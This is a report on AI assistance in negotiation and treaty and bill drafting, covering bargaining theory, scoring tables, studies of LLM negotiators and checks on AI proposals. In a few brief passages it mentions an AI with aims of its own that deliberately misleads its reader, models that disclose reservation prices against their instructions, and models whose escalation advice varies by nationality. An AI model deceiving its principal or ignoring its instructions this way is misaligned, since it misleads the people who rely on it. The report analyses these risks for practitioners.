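# AI assistance in negotiation and policy drafting, and independent assessment of its proposals

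## What AI does in negotiation and policy drafting, and why its proposals need separate checking

Governments, parliaments and companies use AI systems to prepare negotiating positions, draft agreements and regulations, and look for compromises. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that generate text by predicting what comes next. The Belfer Center (2025), a research centre at Harvard University, listed drafting speeches, sorting consular emails and simulating negotiations among the jobs that AI already does for diplomats. In Michigan Public's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?* (2025), Benjamin Jensen, director of a research group called the Futures Lab, described the use of AI in high-stakes decisions as still in its infancy.

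In this report, a *proposal* is a negotiating position, a draft text or a set of policy measures that someone puts forward for adoption, along with the reasons for it. The *proposer* is whoever or whatever produced it, here usually an AI system and the people who prompted it. The AI works on behalf of a *principal* (a person, a ministry, a state), and the other side in a negotiation is the *counterpart*.

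### What Dmitriev said

On 27 November 2026, Kirill Dmitriev, Vladimir Putin's special envoy for investment and economic cooperation, spoke at AI Journey, Sberbank's conference in Moscow, about using AI in negotiations. TASS, the Russian state news agency, published his remarks in English in *AI assists in preparing for talks*. He said you can type in what a diplomatic agreement might look like, and the AI will comment on it. You can then ask, "How can this agreement better reflect Russia's stance", and have it argue Russia's concerns more strongly and address them.

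Several outlets reported this as an admission about Ukraine. According to UNN's *Putin's representative said he is discussing the details of a peace agreement* (2026), Dmitriev was working through a peace agreement with Ukraine with AI's help, but the quotation UNN printed contains only the general question about "this agreement". Gândul, a Romanian news site, reported that Dmitriev spoke about diplomacy in general and did not specify whether he had used the tool in the peace talks. Defence24's *Russia aims to become an AI superpower* also noted that he had not specified whether he had used AI to prepare negotiations, or which model. The Russian account in Vedomosti's *Дмитриев* (2026) uses the impersonal *mozhno*, "one can", throughout. His claim on record is that AI helps people prepare for negotiations and that one can use it this way. None of these reports quotes him as saying that he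 had done so himself, for Ukraine or any other talks.

The circumstances make the suspicion of private AI use plausible, but they are not evidence of it. Russia, Ukraine and the United States had resumed three-way talks in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November, and Dmitriev is one of the Kremlin's main channels to the American envoys. Gândul also recalled that when a 28-point American peace plan appeared a year earlier, Reuters had reported that it was based on a document written by Russians.

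Another, smaller difference between the versions is what the user provides. In TASS's English version the user supplies a sketch of the agreement, while in Vedomosti's account the user loads data and asks what the agreement would look like, which leaves the choice of issues largely to the AI.

The second question is a request for advocacy, whoever writes the first version. An AI that answers it will produce more arguments for Russia's position whether or not the position is sound. It is fair to want that from an adviser, but anyone who later reads the text, in Moscow or on the other side of the negotiation, is reading arguments chosen because they help one side. Defence24 quoted Dmitriev as saying that leaving everything to AI would be "very dangerous for the world" and that people should verify the results every time, but he left open how they should do it.

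### Adviser, drafter, mediator

An AI system can advise one side, draft text, or mediate between sides. These roles can overlap (Dmitriev's two questions combine advising and drafting), but they have different standards. An adviser should favour its principal, while a mediator should be impartial. A drafter's wording outlasts the talks and applies to people who never saw the prompts.

American diplomats have built advisory tools. Paul Kruchoski, a former State Department official, described a six-hour hackathon at which ten teams of diplomats produced ten working tools, including chatbots for negotiation training, without software developers. He also described an officer who used three AI systems to analyse reactions to a policy speech, digest cable traffic and draft recommendations, finishing several days of work in an afternoon. The winner of a 2025 hackathon, ADST's *Negot[AI]tor*, uses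 the oral histories of the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training and the State Department's published historical record to suggest strategies and likely responses. It is still in testing. Kruchoski wrote that the tools he surveyed "are not for high-stakes use". The case for these tools so far rests on time saved and favourable feedback, and neither source includes a measurement of whether anyone negotiated better.

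Other advisory tools work from statistics. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) described Croatia's Bilateral Navigator, which combines economic, cultural, defence and other indicators into profiles of how two countries relate. It covers every possible pair of 193 countries, more than 18,500 in all (193 × 192 ÷ 2 = 18,528), which is too many for a small ministry to keep files on by hand.

The best-documented user of AI for drafting is Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan. In *Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Speech at AI Engineer Singapore* (2026), he explained how he had assembled a personal system from free software. He loads in selected speeches and transcripts, particularly of his own contributions. The software extracts people and things, causes, dates and meanings, and stores them as a linked memory. A small model on his own machine provides semantic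 search, which finds passages close in meaning to a query even if they use different words. He asks questions over WhatsApp, typed or spoken, and can also read the extracts as wiki pages. The system runs on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer, with eight gigabytes of memory. He uses it for first drafts of speeches, and he finds language models useful for briefs and for answers to parliamentary questions.

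Balakrishnan keeps the system safe by loading only public material, so a hacker would get his phone number and some summaries of foreign policy. But published speeches seldom include the worst terms a minister would accept. A draft based on them should sound like him and agree with his past statements, but it can offer little guidance on where to concede. He was firm that whoever uses the system remains responsible for the result, saying "you can delegate work – you cannot delegate accountability".

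In late 2020, during the peace process in Libya, the UN consulted thousands of Libyans through Remesh, an online platform that collects people's answers and analyses them, according to *AI reshaping diplomacy* (Vaswani, 2026). The platform worked on basic mobile phones and handled local dialects, so it reached people whom ordinary consultations might have missed. Its role in the mediation was modest, as it helped the mediators learn what Libyans thought, and Vaswani does not credit it with proposing any terms.

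### The terms of bargaining

Judging advice in any of these roles takes a little vocabulary, which a sale is enough to introduce:

A seller will take no less than 100 for a machine, and a buyer will pay no more than 120. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale.

100 and 120 are the parties' *reservation values*, the worst result each would accept before walking away. The prices between them make up the *bargaining zone*, the set of agreements that every party prefers to no agreement. At 110, each side gains 10.

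The parties can also negotiate a second issue, the delivery date. Early delivery is worth 8 to the buyer and costs the seller 3. A *package* is one choice on every issue, such as "110, late delivery", which gives each party a gain of 10. Under "115, early delivery", the buyer pays 115 for something worth 128, a gain of 13. The seller receives 115, less the 3 for early delivery, against a minimum of 100, a gain of 12. Both gain more than under the first package, so the first was wasteful. The second is an *efficient package* because no change to it can help one party without making the other worse off.

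Dmitriev's second question looks different given these numbers. Suppose the seller's AI starts at a price of 110 with late delivery, and the seller keeps asking it to reflect the seller's position better. The AI raises the price to 114, then 118, then 123. Each increase would benefit the seller if the buyer accepted it, but at 123 the buyer leaves and the seller gets nothing. To know where to stop, the AI would need the buyer's limit of 120, which isn't in the seller's request and which a sensible buyer keeps private.

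Simulation is one way to guess at a delegation's true limit. In *Diplomacy in the Age of AI Agents*, Tono Pérez-Hernández proposes a rehearsal space in which AI agents, trained on delegations' past positions and voting records, react to a draft before a diplomat commits to it. He adds that this is not a prediction. Past positions show what a delegation asked for and votes show what it accepted, but its limit may lie well beyond either.

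### Four faults

Suppose the buyer in the example asks an AI for advice and gets a memo recommending late delivery at 108 as the best terms available. The memo could be bad in four ways, and a check that catches one can miss the other three.

The memo may contain a *factual error*, such as a wrong figure or a fabricated citation. For example, it says a similar machine sold for 105, but the sales record shows 115. Anyone with the record can catch this, but the hard part is remembering to check, because wrong figures are hard to spot in fluent prose. An interviewee in The Foreign Service Journal (2026) expected AI to make diplomats believe they have more information, and more accurate information, than they do, and thought that its authoritative tone makes this worse. According to the Belfer Center's *AI for Diplomats*, a primer for practitioners, human translators at the State Department already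 review all machine translations because the models can make subtle errors.

Suppose instead that every figure in the memo is right. At 108 with late delivery, the buyer gains 12. At 115 with early delivery, the buyer would gain 13, and the seller would be happier too. The AI pursued a low price because nobody told it what early delivery was worth. This is *poor fit with the principal's interests*, and a fact-checker would not catch it. According to the Belfer Center, AI systems do not reliably capture political red lines unless someone encodes them explicitly or the training data reflect them consistently. The check is to compare the proposal with the principal's own priorities and limits, preferably in a list the principal wrote before seeing the memo, since a persuasive memo can change what people think they wanted.

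An *unnoticed slant* is harder to see in any single document. In United Nations language, according to Pérez-Hernández, "took note of" is neutral, "welcomed" implies endorsement, and "condemned" is the strongest rebuke. Using "welcomed" for one country's report may be reasonable. But if forty drafts use it for reports from one group of states and use "took note of" for comparable reports from another, the tool is slanted, though perhaps nobody intended it. The slant can come from the training data, whose biases a model can amplify. Detecting it requires comparing many outputs, for instance from the same request with the countries' names swapped. Comparing drafts with another delegation may not help. Pérez-Hernández worries that if every delegation uses similar tools, their framings and language will converge, and two drafts with the same slant will look like agreement.

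The last fault is *deliberate misdirection*, where someone has arranged the proposal to lead its reader to a conclusion. This may be the person who wrote the prompts, an outsider who fed the system misleading data (the Belfer Center wants systems tested for this before deployment), or, in theory, an AI system with aims of its own. A proposal can mislead even if every sentence is true, as when the memo lists three comparable sales below 110 and leaves out five above 115. Checking the three will reveal no errors, because the proposer chose them to survive a check. The reviewer has to collect sales independently and see whether they support the same recommendation.

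Whether a slant in a draft is a fault depends on who is reading. The slant Dmitriev described asking for would not be a fault from Russia's point of view, as long as the officials who use the text remember it is there. But a counterpart who mistook the same text for a neutral compromise would be badly served.

### Why a treaty is harder to check than a theorem

Each of these checks would reach the same result if the reviewer ignored everything the proposer said in the proposal's favour. A check with this property is an *independent assessment*, and mathematics has a nearly perfect version of it.

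On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation in which the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean proof sets out the definitions and steps in a formal notation, and a computer checks that the conclusion follows from the premises under the stated rules, as Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) explained. Readers can run the check themselves, and the result doesn't depend on who or what wrote the proof or how confidently it is presented.

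Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reported that about 42 percent of the main results had been formalized. Within a day, OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts over a sign error and revised fourteen others. It had already warned that some of the unformalized results could contain problems. Even a complete Lean proof establishes only that the argument is valid, so mathematicians still have to judge whether the result is new and whether it matters.

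Nearly everything about a treaty falls into that second category. Its parties do not share a set of premises, its key words ("adequate", "security", "without delay") have no formal definitions, and much of the case for signing it concerns what people will do afterwards. The only way to assess that case is to break it into claims small enough to test, and to accept that some tests will be stronger than others.

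A trade proposal drafted by an AI might contain this sentence: "Cutting the tariff from 10 to 4 percent, as in the 2015 agreement, will cost 30 million a year, which is the least the other side will accept and a price worth paying." The sentence contains five claims. A reviewer can check the first, that the cut has a precedent in the 2015 agreement, by reading the agreement. The second is arithmetic, since six percentage points on imports of 500 million come to 30 million. The third is an unstated assumption that imports will stay the same. If the lower tariff raises imports to 600 million, the state will collect 24 million instead of 50 million, a loss of 26 million. Economists can estimate how imports will respond, but nobody can verify the estimate in advance. The fourth claim is about the other side's reservation value, which the other side has every reason to hide. The fifth, that the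 price is worth paying, is a judgment for the principal, and a reviewer should give no weight to the AI's confidence about it.

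## Preparing a negotiating position with AI

A negotiating position also depends on the last two claims in that tariff sentence, about what the other side will accept and whether a concession is worth making. Negotiators can make both explicit in a *scoring table*, which lists the points each party assigns to each option on each issue. An AI can help fill in the table and then use it for many later tasks. But some of the numbers have to come from the principal, and mistakes in them affect everything the AI does with the table.

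In a hypothetical case, State A runs a dam on a river upstream of State B. State B wants more water in the dry season and some assurance that the dam is safe, and it could pay A every year in return.

| Issue | Option | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water release | low | 40 | 0 |
| | middle | 25 | 30 |
| | high | 0 | 50 |
| Dam inspection | none | 20 | 0 |
| | joint | 15 | 15 |
| | foreign-led | 0 | 20 |
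| Yearly payment from B to A | zero | 0 | 30 |
| | 50 million | 25 | 20 |
| | 100 million | 40 | 0 |

A party's score for a package is the sum of its points. Low release, no inspection and 100 million would give A 100 points and B nothing. Each side has a reservation value of 45 and walks away from anything lower. The reader can see both columns, but A's negotiators know only their own and have to estimate B's.

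### What A wants

Preparation starts with A's interests, meaning the reasons behind its demands. Suppose A's defence ministry wants no inspectors at the dam. Joint inspection along an agreed route might be acceptable if the reason is a military site next door, but it won't be if the reason is that parliament would see any inspection as a humiliation.

An AI can usefully question the defence, energy and finance ministries separately, ask for the reason behind each demand, and point out where the answers conflict. A poor question wastes a few minutes at most. The risk is greater when the AI supplies the answers, so officials should write their own list first and use the AI to look for gaps in it. They also have to settle who speaks for A when the ministries disagree. Otherwise the AI will smooth over the disagreement with a compromise that nobody in authority has chosen.

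Red lines have to be handled separately from the points. In A's column, moving from joint to foreign-led inspection loses 15 points and raising the payment from 50 to 100 million gains 15, so A scores the same with joint inspection and 50 million as with foreign-led inspection and 100 million. If A's parliament would reject any treaty with foreign-led inspection, the two packages are not equivalent, and no adjustment of the points will fix that. The officials have to delete foreign-led inspection from the table before the AI starts combining options.

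### From interests to points

People can answer questions about trades, even though nobody knows offhand that joint inspection is worth 15 points. Suppose B is already offering 50 million. How much more would A want for accepting joint inspection instead of none? In the table, A loses 5 points from that change and gains 15 from the next 50 million. If the value of money rises evenly over that range, A should want about 17 million more (50 × 5 ÷ 15). If the finance minister hears this and says she would want at least 40 million, the gap between "none" and "joint" should be at least 12 points rather than 5.

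A language model is good at the tedious work of turning a draft table into dozens of such questions in plain language. It can also catch contradictory answers. It should ask about pairs of issues too, because adding up points assumes that the value of one issue doesn't depend on another. That may be false here, since if high releases mean less electricity, A may need the money more when it releases more water.

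The reservation value takes more judgment. A's table gives 60 points to the status quo of low release, no inspection and no payment. A reservation value of 45 means A's ministers expect failed talks to leave A 15 points worse off than that, perhaps because lenders would stop financing its next dam. The status quo is worth 30 to B, so B's reservation value of 45 implies that it has a better alternative, such as a court case it expects to win. An AI can list the consequences of failure and find precedents for them, but the ministers should decide how much those consequences matter. They should write down the reservation value too before they see any packages.

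### Estimating the other side

To fill in B's column, A can draw on speeches, past treaties, votes and whatever its embassy hears. An AI helps mainly by processing large volumes of such material. Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026) covers a February 2026 panel at which Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official, recalled negotiating the organisation's recommendation on AI ethics among 193 countries, with 55,000 comments to process. She said AI could have helped map where each country stood.

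The best-known public attempt at a table like this is a simulator for a peace agreement between Russia and Ukraine, built by the Futures Lab at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. According to CSIS's *Strategic Headwinds*, the researchers reviewed peace proposals published since January 2024 and, with AI assistance, identified 20 possible provisions in four categories: territory and sovereignty, security, economics, and justice. They then asked policy specialists and people close to the negotiations to give each provision two ratings from 0 to 10 for Ukraine, Russia, the United States and Europe. The satisfaction rating measures how well the provision serves that party's interests, and the negotiability rating measures how willing the party is to compromise on it. A statistical model adjusts for differences between the raters, and each party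 has a minimum satisfaction level below which it would probably abandon the talks.

The user drags provisions into a draft agreement. The simulator marks each party's reaction to each provision as support, opposition or willingness to negotiate, and charts each party's satisfaction and negotiability against its minimum. If a party falls below its minimum, the user can press a button to highlight the most promising provisions for improvement, and can try swapping in others.

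Satisfaction and the minimum correspond to the points and reservation values in the water table. Negotiability is a useful addition because a party may score two provisions alike but be far more stubborn about one of them. But all these numbers are experts' estimates of what four governments want, and those governments have reasons to mislead the experts. If the experts overrate Russia's flexibility on some point, the simulator will show a path to agreement that doesn't exist. The simulator is most useful for finding out which estimates a proposed deal depends on. CSIS's *Will Trump's Peace Plan for Ukraine Succeed?* uses the survey in a similar way, comparing the American plan's provisions with the issues the survey had identified as plausible articles of an agreement.

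The language model had a smaller part in this than press reports suggest. CSIS's *Machine Learning Meets War Termination* describes retrieval, in which software looks up relevant passages and gives them to an existing commercial model. The American public broadcaster NPR reported in *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?* (2025) that the lab had trained a model on hundreds of peace treaties. The researchers loaded 333 peace agreements from 1989 to 2018 and 79 news articles. They asked first about peace agreements in general, then about Ukraine, then about obstacles, and finally for three draft deals.

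The drafts show the effect of omitting reservation values. The "minimalist" one opens with a ceasefire and the withdrawal of Russian forces from Ukraine, which is probably the largest concession anyone could ask of Russia. It offers Ukraine no security guarantees. The most ambitious one includes a mutual defence pact between Ukraine and Russia. Both look like peace agreements, but it is hard to imagine either government signing them. CSIS itself recommends using such output for brainstorming, alongside expert judgment.

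*TRADEVERSE* (Banerjee and Dasgupta, 2026) tested how much six models could learn about a country from its public record. It used World Trade Organization minutes, in which members complain about each other's trade measures, sometimes for years. The test covered 1,170 disputes, with an average of almost six meetings each. In one task, with all country names removed, the models correctly identified the defending country 81 to 93 percent of the time. Always guessing the European Union, the most frequent defendant, would have been right 19 percent of the time. The models did about as well with all the names hidden as with only the defendant's hidden, so they were working from the substance of the dispute.

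In another task, the models read the history of a dispute and wrote the defending country's last statement. This task is much closer to what A needs, but the models did much worse on it. The best model, GLM-5.2, scored 60 out of 100 for similarity in meaning and 11 for shared wording. Banerjee and Dasgupta describe the statements as fluent and diplomatically appropriate, with little of the specific content of the real ones. Similarity scores are rough, since a model could predict the right position in different words, but recognising a country by its arguments is still clearly easier than predicting its next move. Neither task involves predicting the reservation value. In one of the disputes, over tariffs on Chinese electric cars, Türkiye first thanked China for its interest and six months later defended the tariffs as protection for an infant industry, and neither answer reveals what Türkiye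 would settle for.

The models also identified some countries more reliably than others. With all names hidden, GPT-OSS-120B identified Western members (counting Japan) 92 percent of the time and other members 75 percent of the time. GLM-5.2 had the smallest gap, at 97 percent against 91 percent. Banerjee and Dasgupta tentatively suggest that the models were trained on more text about Western countries. If that is the reason, an estimate of B's column will be least reliable for the countries on which a foreign ministry is least likely to have specialists.

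A's officials can limit the damage by asking the AI for a low and a high figure for every number in B's column, each with its source. They should also tell the AI which of B's statements they regard as posturing, since they may know this from conversations that aren't on the public record.

### Generating packages

Three issues with three options each make 27 packages (3 × 3 × 3). Nine of them leave A below 45 and eight leave B below 45. The other ten form the bargaining zone, counting a score of exactly 45 as acceptable:

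| Release | Inspection | Payment | A | B | Product of gains over 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| middle | joint | 50 million | 65 | 65 | 20 × 20 = 400 |
| high | joint | 100 million | 55 | 65 | 10 × 20 = 200 |
| middle | none | 50 million | 70 | 50 | 25 × 5 = 125 |
| middle | foreign-led | 50 million | 50 | 70 | 5 × 25 = 125 |
| middle | foreign-led | 100 million | 65 | 50 | 20 × 5 = 100 |
| high | none | 100 million | 60 | 50 | 15 × 5 = 75 |
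| middle | joint | 100 million | 80 | 45 | 35 × 0 = 0 |
| low | joint | zero | 55 | 45 | 10 × 0 = 0 |
| high | none | 50 million | 45 | 70 | 0 × 25 = 0 |
| middle | none | zero | 45 | 60 | 0 × 15 = 0 |

The last column shows the product of the two sides' gains over their reservation values, which offers one way to choose among the packages. The package with the largest product is the *Nash solution*, named after the mathematician John Nash. Here it is middle release, joint inspection and 50 million. The product is zero if either side gains nothing, and for a given total gain it is largest when the gains are equal.

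The rule also avoids comparing A's points with B's, which have no common unit. If B's officials had scored everything out of 200 instead of 100, every product would double and the same package would win. If the rule added the two scores, that change of scale would double the weight of B's wishes for no reason. The Nash solution gives A's negotiators a reference point that they can defend to B, though it doesn't predict what the parties will sign.

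An adviser working only for A would instead pick middle release, joint inspection and 100 million. This package gives A 80 points, the most it can get inside the zone, and leaves B with exactly 45, its estimated limit. But if B's true limit is 46, B walks away and A falls back to 45. The Nash solution is far less sensitive to this estimate. With the rest of the table unchanged, it has the largest product for any limit of B's from 19 to 63. If A's ministers decided that failure would do them no harm, and raised their limit from 45 to 60, five of the ten packages would drop out.

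None of this arithmetic needs a language model. According to Digital Watch, a researcher on the Belfer Center's MOVE 37 project, which studies AI in diplomacy, argued at the February panel for combining language models with older tools from game theory and decision analysis. In the water talks, that means using an ordinary program to list and score the packages. Anyone with the table can then repeat the calculation to check the AI's claim that a package is efficient. The language model is more useful for suggesting options that aren't in the table.

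The treaty could include a drought clause, for example. If the parties sign the 65/65 package and a dry year then limits A to the low release, B has still paid 50 million. A would score 80 and B would score 35, which is well below B's limit. If the clause cancels the payment in years of low release, the dry-year scores are 55 for A and 45 for B, and both sides still have a reason to stay in the treaty.

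*TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) simulates this gap between agreeing and delivering. Six invented countries negotiate tariffs and shares of trade over five simulated years. The software converts their agreements into numbers, rejects any that break the rules, and calculates how much trade happens given what each exporter can produce. It measures the result with an index of economic health that combines growth, inflation, unemployment, trade balance and supply.

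An agent prompted to reason step by step reached agreement 75 percent of the time and ended with an index of 57.1. An agent that also kept a record of past results and a profile of each opponent reached agreement 85 percent of the time and ended with an index of 68.8. Kong and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they conclude that the agreement rate is a poor guide to value, since the five kinds of agent they compared rank in the same order on both measures. But the agreement rate doesn't show how large the differences are. Between those two agents it rises by 10 points, while the share of trade targets met rises from 44 to 71 percent.

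In a second experiment, agents played 20 rounds in a row. The agent that carried lessons from one round to the next improved from 58.2 to 73.2, while an otherwise identical agent that forgot everything between rounds reached only 65.2. A ministry could do something similar by giving the AI a record of how the ministry's earlier agreements worked out. All the language-model agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and Kong and colleagues warn that their agent may be particularly well suited to their simulation.

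### Asking the AI how hard to push

Once A has its packages, its officials may ask the model for tactical advice, such as whether to threaten to reduce the water flow if B stalls. The model's own tendencies can affect that advice. NPR reported that the CSIS researchers asked eight models tens of thousands of questions about deterrence and crises. GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude chose force in fewer than 17 percent of scenarios. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemini chose escalation much more often, up to 45 percent of the time.

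The models also tended to advise imaginary diplomats from the United States, Britain or France to escalate more, and those from Russia or China to de-escalate. A British and a Russian official could therefore have received opposite advice on the same problem. Jensen, the lab's director, said it was very difficult to know why the models answered as they did.

Stefan Heumann, who co-directs a German think tank, objected to the labels. He pointed out that the Munich agreement of 1938 counted as de-escalation at the time and led to catastrophe. So advice that favors escalation less often isn't necessarily better. The advice also varied by country, which is harder to dismiss because the questions were comparable.

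GPT-4o and Qwen2 date from 2024, so their percentages shouldn't be applied to models released in 2026. A's officials can repeat the test on whatever model they use by swapping the two countries' names in the request and running each version a few dozen times. If the AI recommends a threat in 10 percent of runs when the upstream country is named A, and in 40 percent when it is named B, its advice depends partly on the names.

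Negotiators should also define their terms. When the CSIS researchers asked one system about deterrence in the Arctic, its answer treated deterrence as law enforcement and included speculation about arresting Indigenous people for throwing snowballs.

### Rehearsing against a simulated counterpart

The last step before the talks is practice. Slunkin (2025), in *AI-Powered Diplomacy*, imagines a virtual twin of the other negotiator, built from past positions, rhetoric and negotiating style. Two such agents could play out thousands of negotiations and report, for example, that mentioning an old treaty "increases the likelihood of a deal by 34 percent". The example is hypothetical, and a real figure of this kind would need careful reading, because it would describe how often the simulated negotiator agreed, and the real one may respond differently if the simulation is inaccurate.

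Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, give some idea of how much that can be. They used a house sale for which they already had data from human negotiators. The asking price was $240,000, the seller would take no less than $225,000, and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. Each of four OpenAI models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and o4-mini) played both roles in 100 negotiations.

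The humans' median price was $230,000, the middle of the bargaining zone. The models' medians ranged from $225,000 to $228,500, and two were at the seller's limit. The model buyers' offers also centred on $225,000, which Shah and colleagues call anchoring at the extreme. But the printed buyer prompts, which come from a later part of the study, set a target price of $225,000. If the main experiment used the same wording, the models were partly following instructions.

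They also fitted a curve to each side's offers:

*y* = *d* + *b* tanh(*ax* − *c*)

Here *x* is the round and *y* is the offer. The offers centre on *d* and move by up to *b* in either direction, *a* sets how fast they move, and *c* sets when. The rigidity index, 1 − 1.32 ÷ (|*a*| × *T*), where *T* is the number of rounds, is the share of the negotiation outside the period of rapid concessions. Human buyers had a median of 0.64 over 5.6 rounds, so they made most of their concessions in about two rounds. GPT-4.1-mini's buyers had 0.008 over five rounds, so they conceded almost from start to finish. But a curve with four adjustable numbers will fit almost any five or six offers, so the results on price are more reliable than those on pacing.

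The experiment also varied the parties' bargaining strength across six scenarios, giving one or both sides more or less time pressure and better or worse alternatives while keeping the price limits the same. A good simulated seller should get more when the buyer is desperate. But with a description of the house in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini's median price was $225,000 in all six scenarios, and GPT-4.1-nano's stayed between $233,800 and $235,000. GPT-4.1-mini settled at $225,000 every time without the description, and between $230,000 and $233,800 with it. In this experiment, the choice of model and the background information in the prompt affected the price much more than the balance of power did.

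Suppose A rehearses against a simulated B that always gives in at 80/45. A's delegation may conclude that B is weak, but it has only learned how one model behaves. With a second model, the simulated B might never go below 65. It is safer for A to rehearse with several models and several versions of B's column, and to take seriously only the objections that recur.

The four models in that study are all small, from one company, and date from 2024 and 2025. They are too narrow a sample to confirm Shah and colleagues' claim that negotiating ability does not improve with better models, and larger models may do better.

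In the same study, sellers run by three of the models often revealed their reservation price early, although their instructions forbade it. A's officials should therefore keep A's real limit out of any prompt that the simulated B can read. If the AI plays both sides, they should give each role a separate conversation.

How negotiators talk matters as well as the price. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, studied a board game in which seven players compete for Europe and make private promises that they are free to break. They used a language model to sort messages into eight tactics, including discussing moves, reasoning, building rapport, apologising and reassuring, and checked its labels against those of three experts on 128 messages. In human games, players who used any of the eight tactics tended to gain more territory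 that game year. The correlations were modest, from 0.13 for sharing personal thoughts to 0.24 for discussing moves. Since every tactic correlated with gains, part of the relationship may be that engaged players both write more and play better.

Li and colleagues then took 1,000 moments from human games and had three open models, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, write the next reply. The models' mix of tactics differed clearly from the humans'. All three used personal thoughts and reassurance less than the humans did, and the model trained mainly for mathematical and coding problems differed most from the humans. Further training on 18,420 messages from successful human players brought the models closer to the humans, but the gap in those two tactics largely remained. Li and colleagues did not test whether the retrained models won more games.

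A delegation that rehearses only against such models will therefore get plenty of practice at trading proposals but little at the personal side of bargaining. It can still use the models to find weaknesses in its arguments, but a colleague who has met B's negotiators is a better partner for practising the personal side.

### Testing the job in pieces

These studies cover a house sale, an invented trading world, a board game and a set of minutes. Direct tests of AI on foreign policy work are scarce. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) screened the titles and abstracts of 79,954 records on AI and related subjects from 2018 to April 2026, first by keyword and then by closer review of 1,370 candidates. It found 12 relevant evaluations. Five concerned real statecraft, such as escalation in simulated crises or bias over disputed territories, and seven used games such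 as Diplomacy and Civilization.

The count of five is probably too low. It leaves out the CSIS benchmark, which the paper cites elsewhere, and governments may have classified tests of their own. But even several times as many tests would be few for a technology that foreign ministries already use.

They argue against trying to measure whether a model is "good at foreign policy". Negotiators hide their preferences, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, and deciding what counts as success is itself a political act. They propose splitting the work into limited tasks, each with a definite product that someone can check. Their five examples translate easily to the water talks:

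| Task | What testers look for | A test in the water talks |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping actors and constraints | coverage, sources, marked uncertainty | Does the account of B include its farmers' lobby, with a source? |
| Detecting signs of escalation | calibration, few false alarms | Does B's annual military exercise set off a warning? |
| Generating options | trade-offs, legality, peaceful alternatives | Do the options include linking payment to the water delivered? |
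| Reviewing draft language | accurate citations, ambiguities, obligations | Does the review flag "adequate release" as undefined? |
| Tracking compliance | consistency over time, handling of conflicting sources | If the two states' river gauges disagree, does the report give both readings? |

Pozniak and Sania also want comparisons between officials working alone, the model working alone, and the two together. A's ministry could do this on a small scale with a negotiation that has already ended. It would give one team the files as they stood before the talks, a second team the same files and the AI, and have the AI work alone. Each would fill in the counterpart's column, and the ministry would compare the results with what it later learned about the other side's priorities. The outcome may be in the model's training data, so the ministry should choose talks whose results never became public.

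## Drafting treaties, bills and regulations with AI

After negotiators or ministers have decided what they want, someone has to write it in words that officials and courts can apply. Ward Hussey was the principal drafter of tax law in the US House of Representatives for much of the postwar period. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) describes how he worked. Members of Congress and specialist staff might first discuss a tax change as an idea. Hussey then questioned the staff about their choices, the consequences and the alternatives before he and a colleague wrote the text. In the mid-1990s the House tax committee began to require legislative language before it debated a proposal, so text could arrive before anyone had settled the policy.

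A chatbot makes that even easier, because it can turn one sentence of policy into what looks like a complete bill. Drafters who use AI can still follow Hussey's order. They start with written instructions, look up existing law and precedents, produce a first draft, check it for consistency, have an expert revise it, and finish with an explanatory note.

### From instructions to explanatory note

Suppose State B, the downstream country in the water talks, wants to help households buy storage tanks for the dry season. The instruction "Give each household 1,000 towards a tank" leaves open whether the money should be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. Wade Ballou, who from 2016 to 2024 headed the US House Office of Legislative Counsel, whose nonpartisan lawyers draft bills for members, gave the choice between these forms as an example of a nuance that AI will miss.

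A deduction of 1,000 reduces taxable income, so it saves 400 for a household taxed at 40 percent and 200 for one taxed at 20 percent. A credit of 1,000 reduces the tax itself, so it is worth 1,000 to both households. A household that owes no tax gets nothing from the credit unless the law makes it refundable. A grant benefits all three households. An exclusion matters only if someone else, such as an employer, pays for the tank, because it keeps that payment out of the household's taxable income.

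At this stage the AI is most useful for asking questions, such as whether tenants qualify, who inspects the tanks, and what happens if a buyer resells one after a month. The sponsors should answer in writing, because the lawyer who revises the draft will need a separate record to check it against.

The drafter then searches existing law for the current tax act, its definition of "household", and any similar clause, perhaps a credit for solar panels. Reusing that clause saves work and keeps whatever meaning the courts have given it, but may also bring in conditions that make no sense for tanks, such as a certificate from an electrician.

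The first draft may then be very short. Many tax bills consist of small changes to existing acts, which only someone who knows the surrounding law can follow. The tank bill might insert "or water tank" after "solar panel" in section 12. If parliament renumbered the act last year, that line would amend the wrong provision, and a reader couldn't tell from its wording.

A consistency check should catch the error, along with undefined terms, broken cross-references and clashing dates. Software can do much of this without guessing. The House's Comparative Print Suite shows how a proposal would change current law. According to Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol*, it returns an error if it can't determine where a change belongs.

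The expert then compares the text with the sponsors' written answers and tests it on awkward cases, including attempts to find loopholes. A reviewer who sees only the AI's draft can correct what is there but may not notice that a rule on resale is missing.

The explanatory note comes last because it should describe the final text. A note that the AI writes from the instructions will describe what the sponsors asked for, even if the bill does something else. New Zealand's Parliamentary Counsel Office has tested AI for first drafts of these notes, according to an article by the law firm Fasken on Mondaq.

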